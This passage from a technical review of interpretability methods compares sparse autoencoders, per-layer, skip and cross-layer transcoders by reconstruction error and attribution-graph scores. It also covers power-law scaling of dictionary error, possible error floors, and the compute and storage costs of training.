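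Here $z$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $\mathbf{y}$ is the MLP's output and $z'$ is the activation of the later feature. The last factor depends on which neurons are on, which in turn depends on the rest of the input. Suppose the MLP has a single neuron that outputs $\max(0, z + u - 3)$, where $u$ stands for the rest of the input, and the later feature copies that output. With $z = 2$ and $u = 2$, the neuron is on, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 2. With $z = 2$ and $u = 0$, the neuron is off and the estimate is 0, although the earlier feature is as active as before. Neither number describes the connection in general. An average over many inputs would describe it better, but wouldn't show how much the connection matters on the prompt under study.

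The fixed weights between transcoder features would be worth having even if transcoders were slightly less accurate than SAEs.

### Transcoders against autoencoders

To test whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs, Dunefsky and colleagues trained several of each, with different sparsity penalties, on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and on two models from the open research family Pythia (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters). They then inserted each one into its language model and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At comparable sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger ones.

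Merely matching SAEs would have been a good result for transcoders, because an SAE only has to compress the MLP's true output, which it receives, while a transcoder has to compute that output from the MLP's input. However, the tuning favoured transcoders. To save compute, the researchers chose one learning rate by testing transcoders and used it for SAEs as well, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed transcoders. They describe transcoders as roughly as unfaithful to the model as SAEs.

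The researchers also compared how interpretable the features were. They took 50 features from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's MLP inputs, then judged them in shuffled order without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference that could easily be chance.

The advantage of transcoders was much clearer when the researchers traced circuits. They tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without looking at any text that activates it. For one feature in a late layer, they followed the strongest contributions backwards and found earlier features for semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames. They identified these from the weights alone, by multiplying each feature's encoder vector by the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For one early feature,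 the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk". They guessed that the late feature fired on semicolons inside academic citations, and its most strongly activating examples confirmed this. SAEs don't allow this kind of analysis because they provide no fixed weights through the MLP. So moving from SAEs to transcoders mainly changed what researchers could trace, with little or no increase in error.

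### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, repeated the comparison and added a third design. The three researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, began from a limit on what a sparse dictionary can express. While the same 32 features stay active, a transcoder's output can vary in at most 32 directions as its input changes. A real MLP with many active neurons can vary in far more. They therefore gave the transcoder an additional linear path from input to output, called a skip connection:

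$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + W_{skip}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity at $k$. $W_{skip}$ is a dense matrix, and $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ are constant offsets. On Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, $W_{skip}$ adds only about 1% to the parameters of a transcoder with 32,768 features.

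Paulo and colleagues trained every dictionary on 8 billion tokens and measured the percentage rise in cross-entropy loss when they inserted each one into the language model. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
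| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did less damage than SAEs in every row, by margins from 12% on Pythia-410M to 67% on Gemma 2 2B. Plain transcoders did more damage than SAEs in both rows that include them. This conflicts with the earlier result, but the two papers used different language models and training recipes. Dunefsky and colleagues controlled sparsity with a penalty instead of TopK. Going from 32 to 64 active features should also have lowered the plain transcoder's loss, but it raised it, so at least one of those runs may have gone badly. Together, the two papers support only the conclusion that SAEs and plain transcoders have roughly similar error.

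The paper's title refers to a different gain, in how well the features can be explained. The researchers had one language model write an explanation of each feature, and tested whether a model could use the explanation to identify which passages activate the feature. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the scores were 70.2% for SAEs, 78.7% for plain transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders.

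Skip transcoders have lower error, but part of their output comes from a dense matrix that nobody has broken down into readable parts. The table does not show this, because L0 counts only active features and the skip connection is not a feature. A skip transcoder is therefore not as simple as a plain one with the same L0. The researchers left the analysis of the matrix to future work.

### What skip connections do to the graph

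Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for circuits because of their lower error, but they ran no circuit experiments. Lindsey and colleagues did, and Paulo and Shabalin helped write up the result. They had good reason to hope that PLTs with skip connections would behave like a CLT while using a fraction of the memory. Features in a CLT write directly to later layers, and a skip connection carries whatever a feature wrote at one layer into the MLP outputs of later layers.

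On GPT-2, the skip connections lowered reconstruction error at a given sparsity but did not raise the replacement score. The skip versions generally scored worse than the same designs without the connection, except when very few features were active.

The reason the two measures can separate is visible in the linear term. In the local replacement model, the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ arriving at a layer is a sum of parts that come from tokens and features, $\mathbf{x}_{traced}$, and parts that come from earlier error nodes, $\mathbf{x}_{error}$. Leaving aside constant offsets, the skip connection passes on both:

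$$W_{skip}\,\mathbf{x} = W_{skip}\,\mathbf{x}_{traced} + W_{skip}\,\mathbf{x}_{error}.$$

All of this vector helps to match the MLP's output, so all of it lowers the transcoder's reconstruction error. But only the traced part raises the replacement score, and the rest counts as influence from error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the connection carries errors forward from earlier layers and amplifies their effect on later layers.

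Skip transcoders did somewhat better on Llama 3.2 1B. Their replacement scores were again worse at a given reconstruction error, but they reduced the error enough to have a net advantage over plain PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had. Judged by reconstruction error alone, skip connections would have looked like clear progress on both models.

### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the 18-layer model 18L, giving each design 10 million features in total. The CLT did better on reconstruction error, sparsity and the interpretability of its features. Switching from PLTs to CLTs also raised average graph scores across their test prompts more than any other change of method they tried.

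Much of the improvement in the graphs comes from shorter paths. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capital cities, the average path from the prompt's tokens to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the PLTs' graph. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the norm of the residual stream, which grows from layer to layer in many language models, including 18L. Each part of the model reads a normalised version of the stream, so information from early layers fades unless later MLPs write it again more strongly. PLTs need a new feature for every rewrite, while a CLT can use one for the whole series. If the PLTs lack a feature for even one rewrite, the trace ends there.

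A rough calculation indicates how much of the gain comes from shorter paths. Ameisen and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it combines two of their prompts. They give path lengths for the analogy prompt, and graph scores for the prompt that 18L completes with "telephone", where completeness was 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with the PLTs. Suppose that completeness is the chance of avoiding an error node at each step back through the graph, and that this chance is the same at every step. The replacement score should then be close to completeness raised to the power of the path length:

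$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40.$$

Ameisen and colleagues report scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs on the telephone prompt, so the approximation is good. We can also use it to vary each factor separately. If the PLTs kept their completeness of 0.78 but had paths as short as the CLT's, their score would rise from 0.40 to $0.78^{2.3}$, or 0.56. If they kept their long paths but had the CLT's completeness, it would rise only to $0.80^{3.7}$, or 0.44. By this estimate, shorter paths account for about four fifths of the CLT's advantage.

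The telephone prompt alone gives nearly the same answer. Its backward walks average 1.95 steps with the CLT and 2.86 with the PLTs. By the exact relation between the two scores, PLTs with the CLT's shorter walks and their own completeness would have a replacement score of $1 - 1.95 \times 0.22$, or about 0.57. With their own longer walks and the CLT's completeness, they would have a score of $1 - 2.86 \times 0.20$, or about 0.43. Length and error are not fully separate, since a walk stops when it reaches an error node, so error also shortens walks.

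Two prompts are too few to estimate the proportion for 18L in general. Also, shorter paths indicate better fidelity only if the original model computes by the shorter route. Researchers can determine this with perturbation tests but not from graph scores.

### The same comparison at equal cost

Matching the number of features favours the CLT, because its features have more parameters on average. The CLT for 18L covers 17 layers. A feature at the first layer has 17 decoder vectors and a feature at the last has one, for an average of nine, while every PLT feature has one. Features in both designs also have one encoder vector each, so the CLT averages ten vectors per feature and the PLTs have two. The CLT therefore had five times as many parameters in the 10-million-feature comparison.

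Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the designs using equal amounts of training compute. CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others. Each CLT feature took more compute, but CLTs needed far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The researchers did not use sparse kernels, programs that save time by skipping inactive features, which would have reduced the compute needed for CLTs more than for PLTs. They conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and add that groups who find PLTs easier to train can expect interesting results from them too.

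Lindsey and colleagues studied the same question on GPT-2, using PLTs and CLTs with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The PLTs had 131,072 features in each layer and the CLTs had 32,768. In a 12-layer model, a CLT of that width has 12 sets of encoder vectors and 78 sets of decoder vectors, or about 2.9 million vectors in total, compared with about 3.1 million for the PLTs. The researchers trained each dictionary on 100 million tokens and plotted the average replacement score over 260 prompts against the number of active features.

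At equal sparsity, with a few hundred active features per token or fewer, the CLTs generally scored higher, meaning that more of the graph led back to the prompt. The researchers described the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". The CLTs also scored higher than the PLTs on Llama 3.2 1B. The training runs were short (the largest CLT for 18L was trained on about 3 billion tokens), and longer ones might widen or close the gap. Still, the result suggests a smaller advantage for CLTs than the telephone prompt did, where the CLT's replacement score was 0.24 higher. Some of that difference may reflect the CLT's larger number of parameters.

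The joint study also looked for ways to get the benefit of cross-layer features with fewer parameters. In an incremental CLT, features from different layers share the decoder weights that write to a given layer, which cuts the number of parameters per feature to about that of a PLT. Incremental CLTs did no better than PLTs with the same number of parameters. Adding a skip connection raised their scores to about the level of ordinary CLTs, for reasons the researchers were still investigating.

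Nobody has established why cross-layer connections help. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that part of each MLP is close to linear and that the cross-layer decoders carry a feature's effect through that part. But a skip connection should be able to carry this effect too, and skip PLTs did not match CLTs on either model. Without an accepted explanation, it is hard to predict whether another change of architecture would bring a similar improvement.

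### Sharing out active features between layers

Later work has also tried to improve the CLT itself. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of deciding which features may be active, using CLTs with 32,768 features per layer trained on 3.2 billion tokens of activations from Qwen3-8B-Base. One of the four, Per-Layer TopK, is still a CLT despite its name, and keeps exactly ten features active in each of the 36 layers. The new rule, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the same total of 360 but lets the number in each layer vary. For every token, it ranks the features from all layers together by activation multiplied by the length of their decoder vectors, and keeps the top 360.

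| CLT design | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects the strongest features across a whole training batch, so features compete across tokens as well as layers. During training, it worked slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK, with an FVU of 26.98%. At inference there is no batch, so each feature needs a fixed threshold instead. The estimated thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, so fewer features fired and the error rose.

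The largest gap in the table, about five points of FVU between JumpReLU and Cross-Layer TopK, is the least informative about progress. More than two fifths of the JumpReLU features were dead, meaning they had not fired in the last 8.2 million tokens of training. That left about 19,000 working features per layer instead of nearly 33,000. Based on how error falls with dictionary size in Zhuo and colleagues' results, a loss of that size would alone raise Cross-Layer TopK's error from 27.1% to about 29.5%, which is nearly half the gap. Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the same tests on more than one activation function, got their best CLTs on GPT-2 with JumpReLU, but they warn that it needs careful tuning and that poor settings kill many features. Zhuo and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty from the one in the original CLT recipe, and they also found the result sensitive to the penalty's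 strength. Their comparison is good evidence that TopK is easier to train, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned JumpReLU CLT by five points.

Per-Layer TopK is the fairer baseline for Cross-Layer TopK because the two have the same number of active features and almost the same number of dead ones. Cross-Layer TopK lowered FVU by 0.57 points relative to this baseline, or about 2% of the error. It also raised completeness by 0.008 and the replacement score by 0.04.

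The replacement score rose five times as much as completeness, largely because reductions in error add up over several steps. In these graphs, the average scores imply a backward walk of about four steps under either rule, so a small reduction in error at each step counts about four times. If walk length didn't change, an improvement of 0.008 in completeness would raise the replacement score by about 0.03, which is most of the observed gain. This relation is exact for a single graph but only approximate for averages over 100 prompts. Cross-Layer TopK left path length almost unchanged and lost a little less to error at each step, whereas the CLT's gain on the telephone prompt came mainly from shorter paths.

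Error by layer shows where the improvement came from and that it made little difference overall. Under Per-Layer TopK, FVU peaked at over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and fell below 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK gave most of layers 10 to 22 an average of 12 to 14 features, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and gave the last layer fewer than one. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with its reconstruction error under Per-Layer TopK. Layer 3 also received nearly 14 features despite its low error, probably because an early feature can contribute to every later layer.

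Moving features between layers lowered error in the first 27 layers but raised it in the last nine, by as much as 2.2 points in layer 35. In layers 15 to 19, the extra features lowered FVU by only 1.3 to 1.6 points, so each still has more than 38% of its variance unexplained. Removing that error would take more active features, larger dictionaries or a different kind of dictionary, because a better division of the same 360 features can't do it.

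### Which steps were large

Transcoders gave researchers fixed connections through an MLP for the first time, but they did not reliably reduce error compared with SAEs. Adding skip connections cut error relative to SAEs by a third on Llama 3.2 1B and by two thirds on Gemma 2 2B, though little of this improvement carried over to attribution graphs. The graphs improved most with CLTs in 2025, but the improvement looks smaller when CLTs are compared with PLTs that have the same number of parameters. In 2026, Cross-Layer TopK was only slightly better than a sound baseline on every measure.

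These gains don't establish a trend, because none of the experiments tests every architecture from SAEs to Cross-Layer TopK on the same language model. The models range from GPT-2 small to one with 8 billion parameters, so part of any difference between an early result and a late one comes from the model under study. The evidence for steady improvement has to come from experiments that hold the model and architecture fixed and vary only the dictionary size.

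## How error falls as dictionaries grow, and what that costs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total features on 18L and 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku. Error fell on both models as the dictionaries grew, reaching about 11.5% on 18L and 21.7% on Haiku with the largest dictionaries. The number of active features stayed roughly constant on 18L and fell on Haiku, so the improvement did not come from having more features active. The features also scored better on two automated measures of interpretability as the dictionaries grew.

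The larger dictionaries also trained for longer, because the researchers increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features. On Haiku, they also raised the sparsity penalty with dictionary size, because L0 would otherwise have grown. These sweeps therefore measure the combined effect of more features and different training settings, and the effect of the extra features alone could be smaller.

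Haiku's largest CLT left nearly twice as much error as 18L's, even though it had three times as many features, 2.7 times as many active features per token and about five times as much training data (16 billion tokens against 3 billion). Part of the difference may come from the data, since the Haiku CLT also trained on fine-tuning text, but the most likely explanation is that a more capable model is harder to imitate. If so, dictionaries have to keep growing as models improve just to hold the error steady.

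### A scaling law for cross-layer transcoders

Zhuo and colleagues ran a cleaner sweep on Qwen3-8B-Base. Their Cross-Layer TopK rule fixes the number of active features exactly, so they could change the size of the dictionary without changing its sparsity, and they trained every CLT on the same 3.2 billion tokens. In one series they varied $m$, the number of features per layer, from 8,192 to 32,768, with an average of $k = 10$ active features per layer. In the other they kept $m$ at 32,768 and varied $k$ from 5 to 20. FVU followed a power law in both:

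$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}.$$

Doubling the dictionary lowers the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%.

The largest dictionary had an FVU of 27.1%, which puts the fitted line at about 33.8% for 8,192 features per layer and 30.2% for 16,384. The first doubling removes 3.5 percentage points and the second removes 3.2. In sweeps on 18L and Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "large but diminishing returns" in graph scores from adding features. This finding is compatible with steady progress as well as with an approaching plateau, because a power law gives smaller absolute returns even while each doubling removes the same proportion of the error.

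Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have similar exponents in a quite different setting, when they are trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole passage. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents ranging from 0.12 with 16 active features to 0.17 with 64, for SAEs trained on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts.

### What it takes to halve the error

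Suppose that error follows a power law in the number of features $N$, with exponent $a$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = C\,N^{-a}.$$

Halving the error means finding a dictionary size $N'$ for which $(N'/N)^{-a} = 1/2$, which gives

$$\frac{N'}{N} = 2^{1/a}.$$

The answer is very sensitive to the exponent:

| Exponent $a$ | Features needed to halve the error | Features needed to quarter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,024 times as many | about 1 million times as many |
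| 0.16 | 76 times as many | about 5,800 times as many |
| 0.20 | 32 times as many | 1,024 times as many |

The Qwen CLT has 32,768 features in each of 36 layers, or about 1.2 million in total. With the fitted exponent of 0.16, halving its FVU from 27.1% to 13.5% would take about 90 million features, three times as many as the largest Haiku dictionary has. Halving it again, to 6.8%, would take nearly 7 billion.

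Error falls as a power law in the number of active features, $k$, with an exponent of 0.13. Halving the error by raising $k$ alone would therefore take about 200 times as many active features, or 2,000 in every layer, and the graphs would be unreadable. Quadrupling $k$ might be a compromise, giving 1,440 active features per token. If the two power laws can be multiplied together, the dictionary would still have to grow about 25-fold to halve the error.

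If every error vector kept its direction, halving FVU would also weaken the edges leaving error nodes in an attribution graph by only 29%. FVU measures squared error, but those edges are proportional to the error vector itself, whose length would fall to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ of its original value. To halve the strength of those edges, FVU would have to fall to a quarter of its original value, which would take 5,800 times as many features.

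The Qwen CLT's average scores give a rough estimate of the effect. Its completeness of 0.902 means that error nodes supply 9.8% of the input at a typical step back through the graph. Making their edges 29% weaker would reduce that share to about 7.1%. If the backward walks kept their average length of 3.9 steps, the replacement score would rise from 0.617 to about 0.72. This estimate is slightly too high, because walks get longer when fewer of them stop at error nodes. Even with a dictionary 76 times as large, more than a quarter of the influence on the output would still come from error nodes.

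### How a floor would change the forecast

These forecasts assume that the power law continues far beyond the sizes anyone tested. Zhuo and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes, with no term for error that remains at any size, and their dictionaries span only a factor of four. A law with such a term, usually called a floor or irreducible error, has the form

$$\mathrm{FVU} = C\,m^{-a} + B,$$

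where $B$ is the error that no number of features would remove. The table below compares four versions. Each passes through the same two points, 33.8% at 8,192 features per layer and 27.1% at 32,768.

| Floor $B$ | Exponent $a$ | FVU at 16,384 features per layer | Features needed to halve 27.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 30.25% | 76 times as many |
| 5% | 0.19 | 30.21% | 140 times as many |
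| 10% | 0.24 | 30.15% | 720 times as many |
| 15% | 0.32 | 30.06% | No number is enough |

In the middle of the tested range, the four versions differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, about a third of the gap between two of the TopK rules that Zhuo and colleagues compared. The sweep therefore gives almost no information about whether a floor exists. Yet the forecasts range from reaching the target with 76 times as many features to never reaching it. The power law is good evidence that doubling this dictionary once or twice more would help, but it doesn't show how far the error would eventually fall.

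### The floor in autoencoder scaling laws

With larger dictionaries to work from, researchers did find a floor for SAEs. Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted the following law to SAEs trained on GPT-4, with $n$ features of which $k$ are active:

$$L \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

$L$ is the reconstruction error. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so it is the floor. In the first term, error falls faster with $n$ when $k$ is larger, so extra features help more when more of them can be active. The floor also falls as $k$ rises, but only by about 6% for each doubling.

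With $k = 10$, the average number per layer in the Qwen CLT, the law reduces to

$$L \approx 1.10\,n^{-0.114} + 0.22.$$

For the GPT-4 SAE with 32,768 features, the first term is 0.34 and the total is 0.56, so the floor makes up about 39% of the error. If the floor made up the same share of the Qwen CLT's error, it would be 10.6%, close to the floor in the case where halving the error takes 720 times as many features. The two models and dictionaries are too different for this to be a prediction, but it makes a floor of that size plausible.

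Zhuo and colleagues say their exponents are of the same order as those the SAE law implies over a comparable range. The match is loose for dictionary size. By the formula above, total error falls with an exponent of about 0.07 between 8,192 and 32,768 features, less than half their 0.16. Under the SAE law, a floor also makes up a growing share of the error as dictionaries grow. With 32 active features, that share is about 42% at 32,768 features and two thirds at 16.8 million.

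Gao and colleagues also varied the language model. With $k$ fixed, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and the exponent got worse too. This agrees with the gap between 18L and Haiku. It also makes it less likely that fidelity will keep pace with model growth, since each generation of models would start with a higher error and gain less from every doubling of the dictionary.

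The GPT-4 law describes a single layer, and other layers can behave differently. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted separate laws to all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published SAEs. The exponent varied from layer to layer, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted it better than depth alone. One useful measure was intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a given point. In many models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers.

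If CLTs behave the same way, the average exponent of 0.16 overstates how quickly error would fall with dictionary size in the middle layers, where the Qwen CLT's error is highest. A larger dictionary would first reduce error in layers that are already easy to reconstruct.

### What would make a floor real

Whether a floor is real depends on what makes up the leftover error, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter". It could be rare concepts that have no feature yet, or something that sparse features can't represent.

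*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) tries to separate these possibilities by splitting an SAE's error into two parts. The linear part is what a linear function of the original activation can predict, and the nonlinear part is the rest. If an activation is a sum of feature directions and the SAE lacks some of them, a linear function can predict much of what is missing, so missing features should leave mostly linear error.

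Engels and colleagues report that about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, can be linearly predicted from the activation. The nonlinear part seemed different in kind. A new SAE trained on it had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable features than one trained on the linear part. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation, which they take as a sign that it contains fewer features the original SAE has yet to learn. They suggest that some of it may be "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates.

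They also found that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones, which could still be consistent with slow progress on a long list of rare concepts. Zaher and colleagues cite a finding that is harder to reconcile with slow progress. In earlier work on the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew about tenfold. If the linear error shrinks and the nonlinear error doesn't, the total error would level off at a floor.

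Geometry offers one explanation of where such error comes from. Suppose that activations lie on a curved surface with $d$ dimensions, and that the dictionary may use only one feature at a time. With $n$ features spread evenly over the surface, the distance from a typical point to the nearest feature is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, so the squared error falls as

$$n^{-2/d}.$$

On a circle, where $d = 1$, doubling the dictionary cuts the error to a quarter. At $d = 12$, doubling it cuts the error by only 11%, about the same as for the Qwen CLT. The error has no floor in this simple case, since enough features would cover the surface to any desired precision. But at high dimensions the error falls so slowly that, in practice, there is effectively a floor.

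Zaher and colleagues tested a fuller version of this idea by training SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. Dimension determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size they trained. The curvature result is weaker evidence for a floor than it seems, because a larger dictionary might remove some of the remaining error. On the real Gemma models, they could fit a floor at only six layers per model, where SAEs of at least three sizes were available. The fitted floors were higher where the geometry predicted they would be.

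Curved surfaces could also mislead researchers in the opposite direction, by making error fall while the dictionary learns little new. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how an SAE divides its features among the concepts in the data. Some concepts are manifolds, meaning they take a continuous range of values in several dimensions instead of being present or absent. Under some conditions, the SAE learns far fewer concepts than it has features.

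For example, a dictionary might represent dates with 50 features spread around a circle. Adding 50 more would represent every date slightly more accurately. If dates are common enough, this would reduce the total error more than a first feature for some rare chemical would, so training would favour the date features. Reconstruction error would keep falling, perhaps along a clean power law, but the rare chemical would still be missing from every attribution graph. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs.

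A floor can also be an artefact of training. If every dictionary in a sweep gets the same amount of data, each feature in a larger one has fewer examples to learn from, and error may level off as a result. Zhuo and colleagues chose 3.2 billion tokens because the loss had stopped improving by then, but a dictionary 76 times as large might need far more. Dead features, which never fire, have a similar effect if their share grows with dictionary size, because larger dictionaries then have fewer working features than their nominal size suggests. Researchers could rule out both causes by training the largest dictionaries for longer and preventing dead features, and a floor that remained would probably be real.

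All of this work concerns SAEs, and CLTs may do worse. A CLT has to imitate a computation, so some of its error may come from computing the wrong thing, and that error may not follow the SAE pattern.

Zaher and colleagues cite evidence that putting an SAE's reconstruction into a language model can raise the loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. Even a correct forecast of FVU therefore does not predict how much damage the remaining error does.

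### Published results in order of date

Comparing published CLTs by date is another way to look for progress. In this table, L0 is per token, and the feature counts cover all layers.

| Date | Model | Features | L0 | Training tokens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 18L | 10 million | 88 | 3 billion | 11.5% (normalised) |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 16 billion | 21.7% (normalised) |
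| March 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 million | Below 100 | 300 million | 20–30% (FVU) |
| November 2026 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 3.2 billion | 27.1% (FVU) |

The Llama row comes from *CLT-Forge*, which reports the same error range for GPT-2. Its L0 had dropped below 100 a third of the way through training and was still falling.

The error rises over time, but not because the method got worse. The 2026 dictionaries are at most roughly a tenth the size of the 2025 ones, because the groups that trained them had less compute. The language models also differ in size, training and how hard they are to approximate. The error figures may also have been calculated with different denominators and different handling of tokens with extreme activations.

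The lowest error of 2026 comes from an image model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that CLTs explained 89–95% of the variance in the model's activations, an FVU of 5–11%. The model was processing small images from a standard set of 100 categories, so the result has little bearing on whether CLTs for language models have improved.

To correct for dictionary size, one can extrapolate the Qwen scaling law. If it held all the way to 30 million features, a Qwen CLT of that size would have an FVU of about 16%, or 17% with L0 reduced to 235 to match Haiku's. That is lower than Haiku's 21.7%, which could be because training methods have improved since 2025 or because Qwen3-8B-Base is easier to imitate than Haiku. The extrapolation is also a long one, since the law was fitted over a fourfold range of dictionary sizes and 30 million features is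 25 times the largest of them.

Because of these differences, the results can't establish a trend over time. That would require training the 2025 and 2026 methods on the same model, with the same number of features and the same data. The most capable model in the table is still Haiku, which dates from October 2024. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still use a March 2025 result from Ameisen and colleagues to describe the fidelity of full replacement models.

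### What training costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train a CLT for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming H100 chips running at half their maximum speed.

| | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Operations | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
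| H100 hours | 210 | 3,844 |

The second model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its CLT takes 18 times as much compute. A factor of 7.5 comes from having 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the model's shape. It has 42 layers instead of 26, so the average CLT feature has 22.5 encoder and decoder vectors instead of 14.5, which accounts for a factor of about 1.55. The rest comes from the vectors being longer.

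Training a dense network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the estimates correspond to CLTs with about 63 billion and 380 billion parameters. That is roughly 30 and 40 times as many as the language models they explain.

Depth is the main reason. Because features write to every later layer as well as their own, the number of decoder matrices for a model with $L$ layers is

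$$L + (L-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers and needs 666 of them. A model twice as deep, with the same number of features per layer, would need 2,628, nearly four times as many.

By Zhuo and colleagues' operation counts, skipping inactive features should cut the arithmetic in a training step on Qwen by a factor of about 56, but their fastest program ran only 2.9 times as fast as the baseline. Lindsey and colleagues found that the speed of such programs depends almost entirely on how quickly the chip can fetch decoder vectors from memory, so running time falls much less than the amount of arithmetic.

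Skipping inactive features also doesn't reduce the number of parameters, which must all still fit in memory during training. The usual training algorithm keeps running statistics for each parameter that take up more space than the parameter itself. Lindsey and colleagues had some success with a version of it that halves this overhead, but they were still evaluating it.

The compute that CLTs require affects which ones exist. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes single-layer transcoders for every layer of all five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest (270 million and 1 billion). To save compute, the team started each multi-layer dictionary from features that single-layer ones had already learned, leaving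 out near-duplicates from later layers.

Data storage is another obstacle for smaller groups. Lindsey and colleagues put the activations from one billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 130 terabytes. *CLT-Forge* used 300 million tokens and compressed the activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Its Llama CLT took 17 hours to train on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. However, the compression reduces fidelity, because storing the numbers at lower precision introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5% before the CLT is trained.

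Training speed gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to halve the Qwen CLT's error. With the fastest program, 128 chips processed 8,192 tokens in 0.355 seconds. At that speed, the whole run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours, or 4,900 chip-hours, excluding the compute for running Qwen itself. If the error has no floor, halving it would take a dictionary 76 times as large, which would need about 375,000 chip-hours on the same data. A large AI company could devote that much compute to an important model. But Ameisen and colleagues lengthen training almost in proportion to dictionary size, which here would bring the total close to 30 million chip-hours. Few organisations would use that much compute to interpret one 8-billion-parameter model. Zhuo and colleagues say that limited compute already kept them from training anything larger.

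More compute can also make the features less useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which Haiku produces the word, and features became more specific as the CLT grew. They also saw signs that larger dictionaries respond to perturbations slightly less faithfully. A researcher can group the narrow features by hand, but this takes a lot of work and probably loses information. A smaller CLT has more general features but leaves more of the model's computation in the error nodes.

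## Tests that replace every MLP at once

The error figures in scaling studies come from transcoders that are given the original model's activations. In the full replacement model, later transcoders receive activations distorted by the errors of earlier ones, so a transcoder with a low FVU can still perform badly. Replacing every MLP at once is the hardest test of fidelity and the closest to what a whole-model replacement would have to do.

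### How errors accumulate

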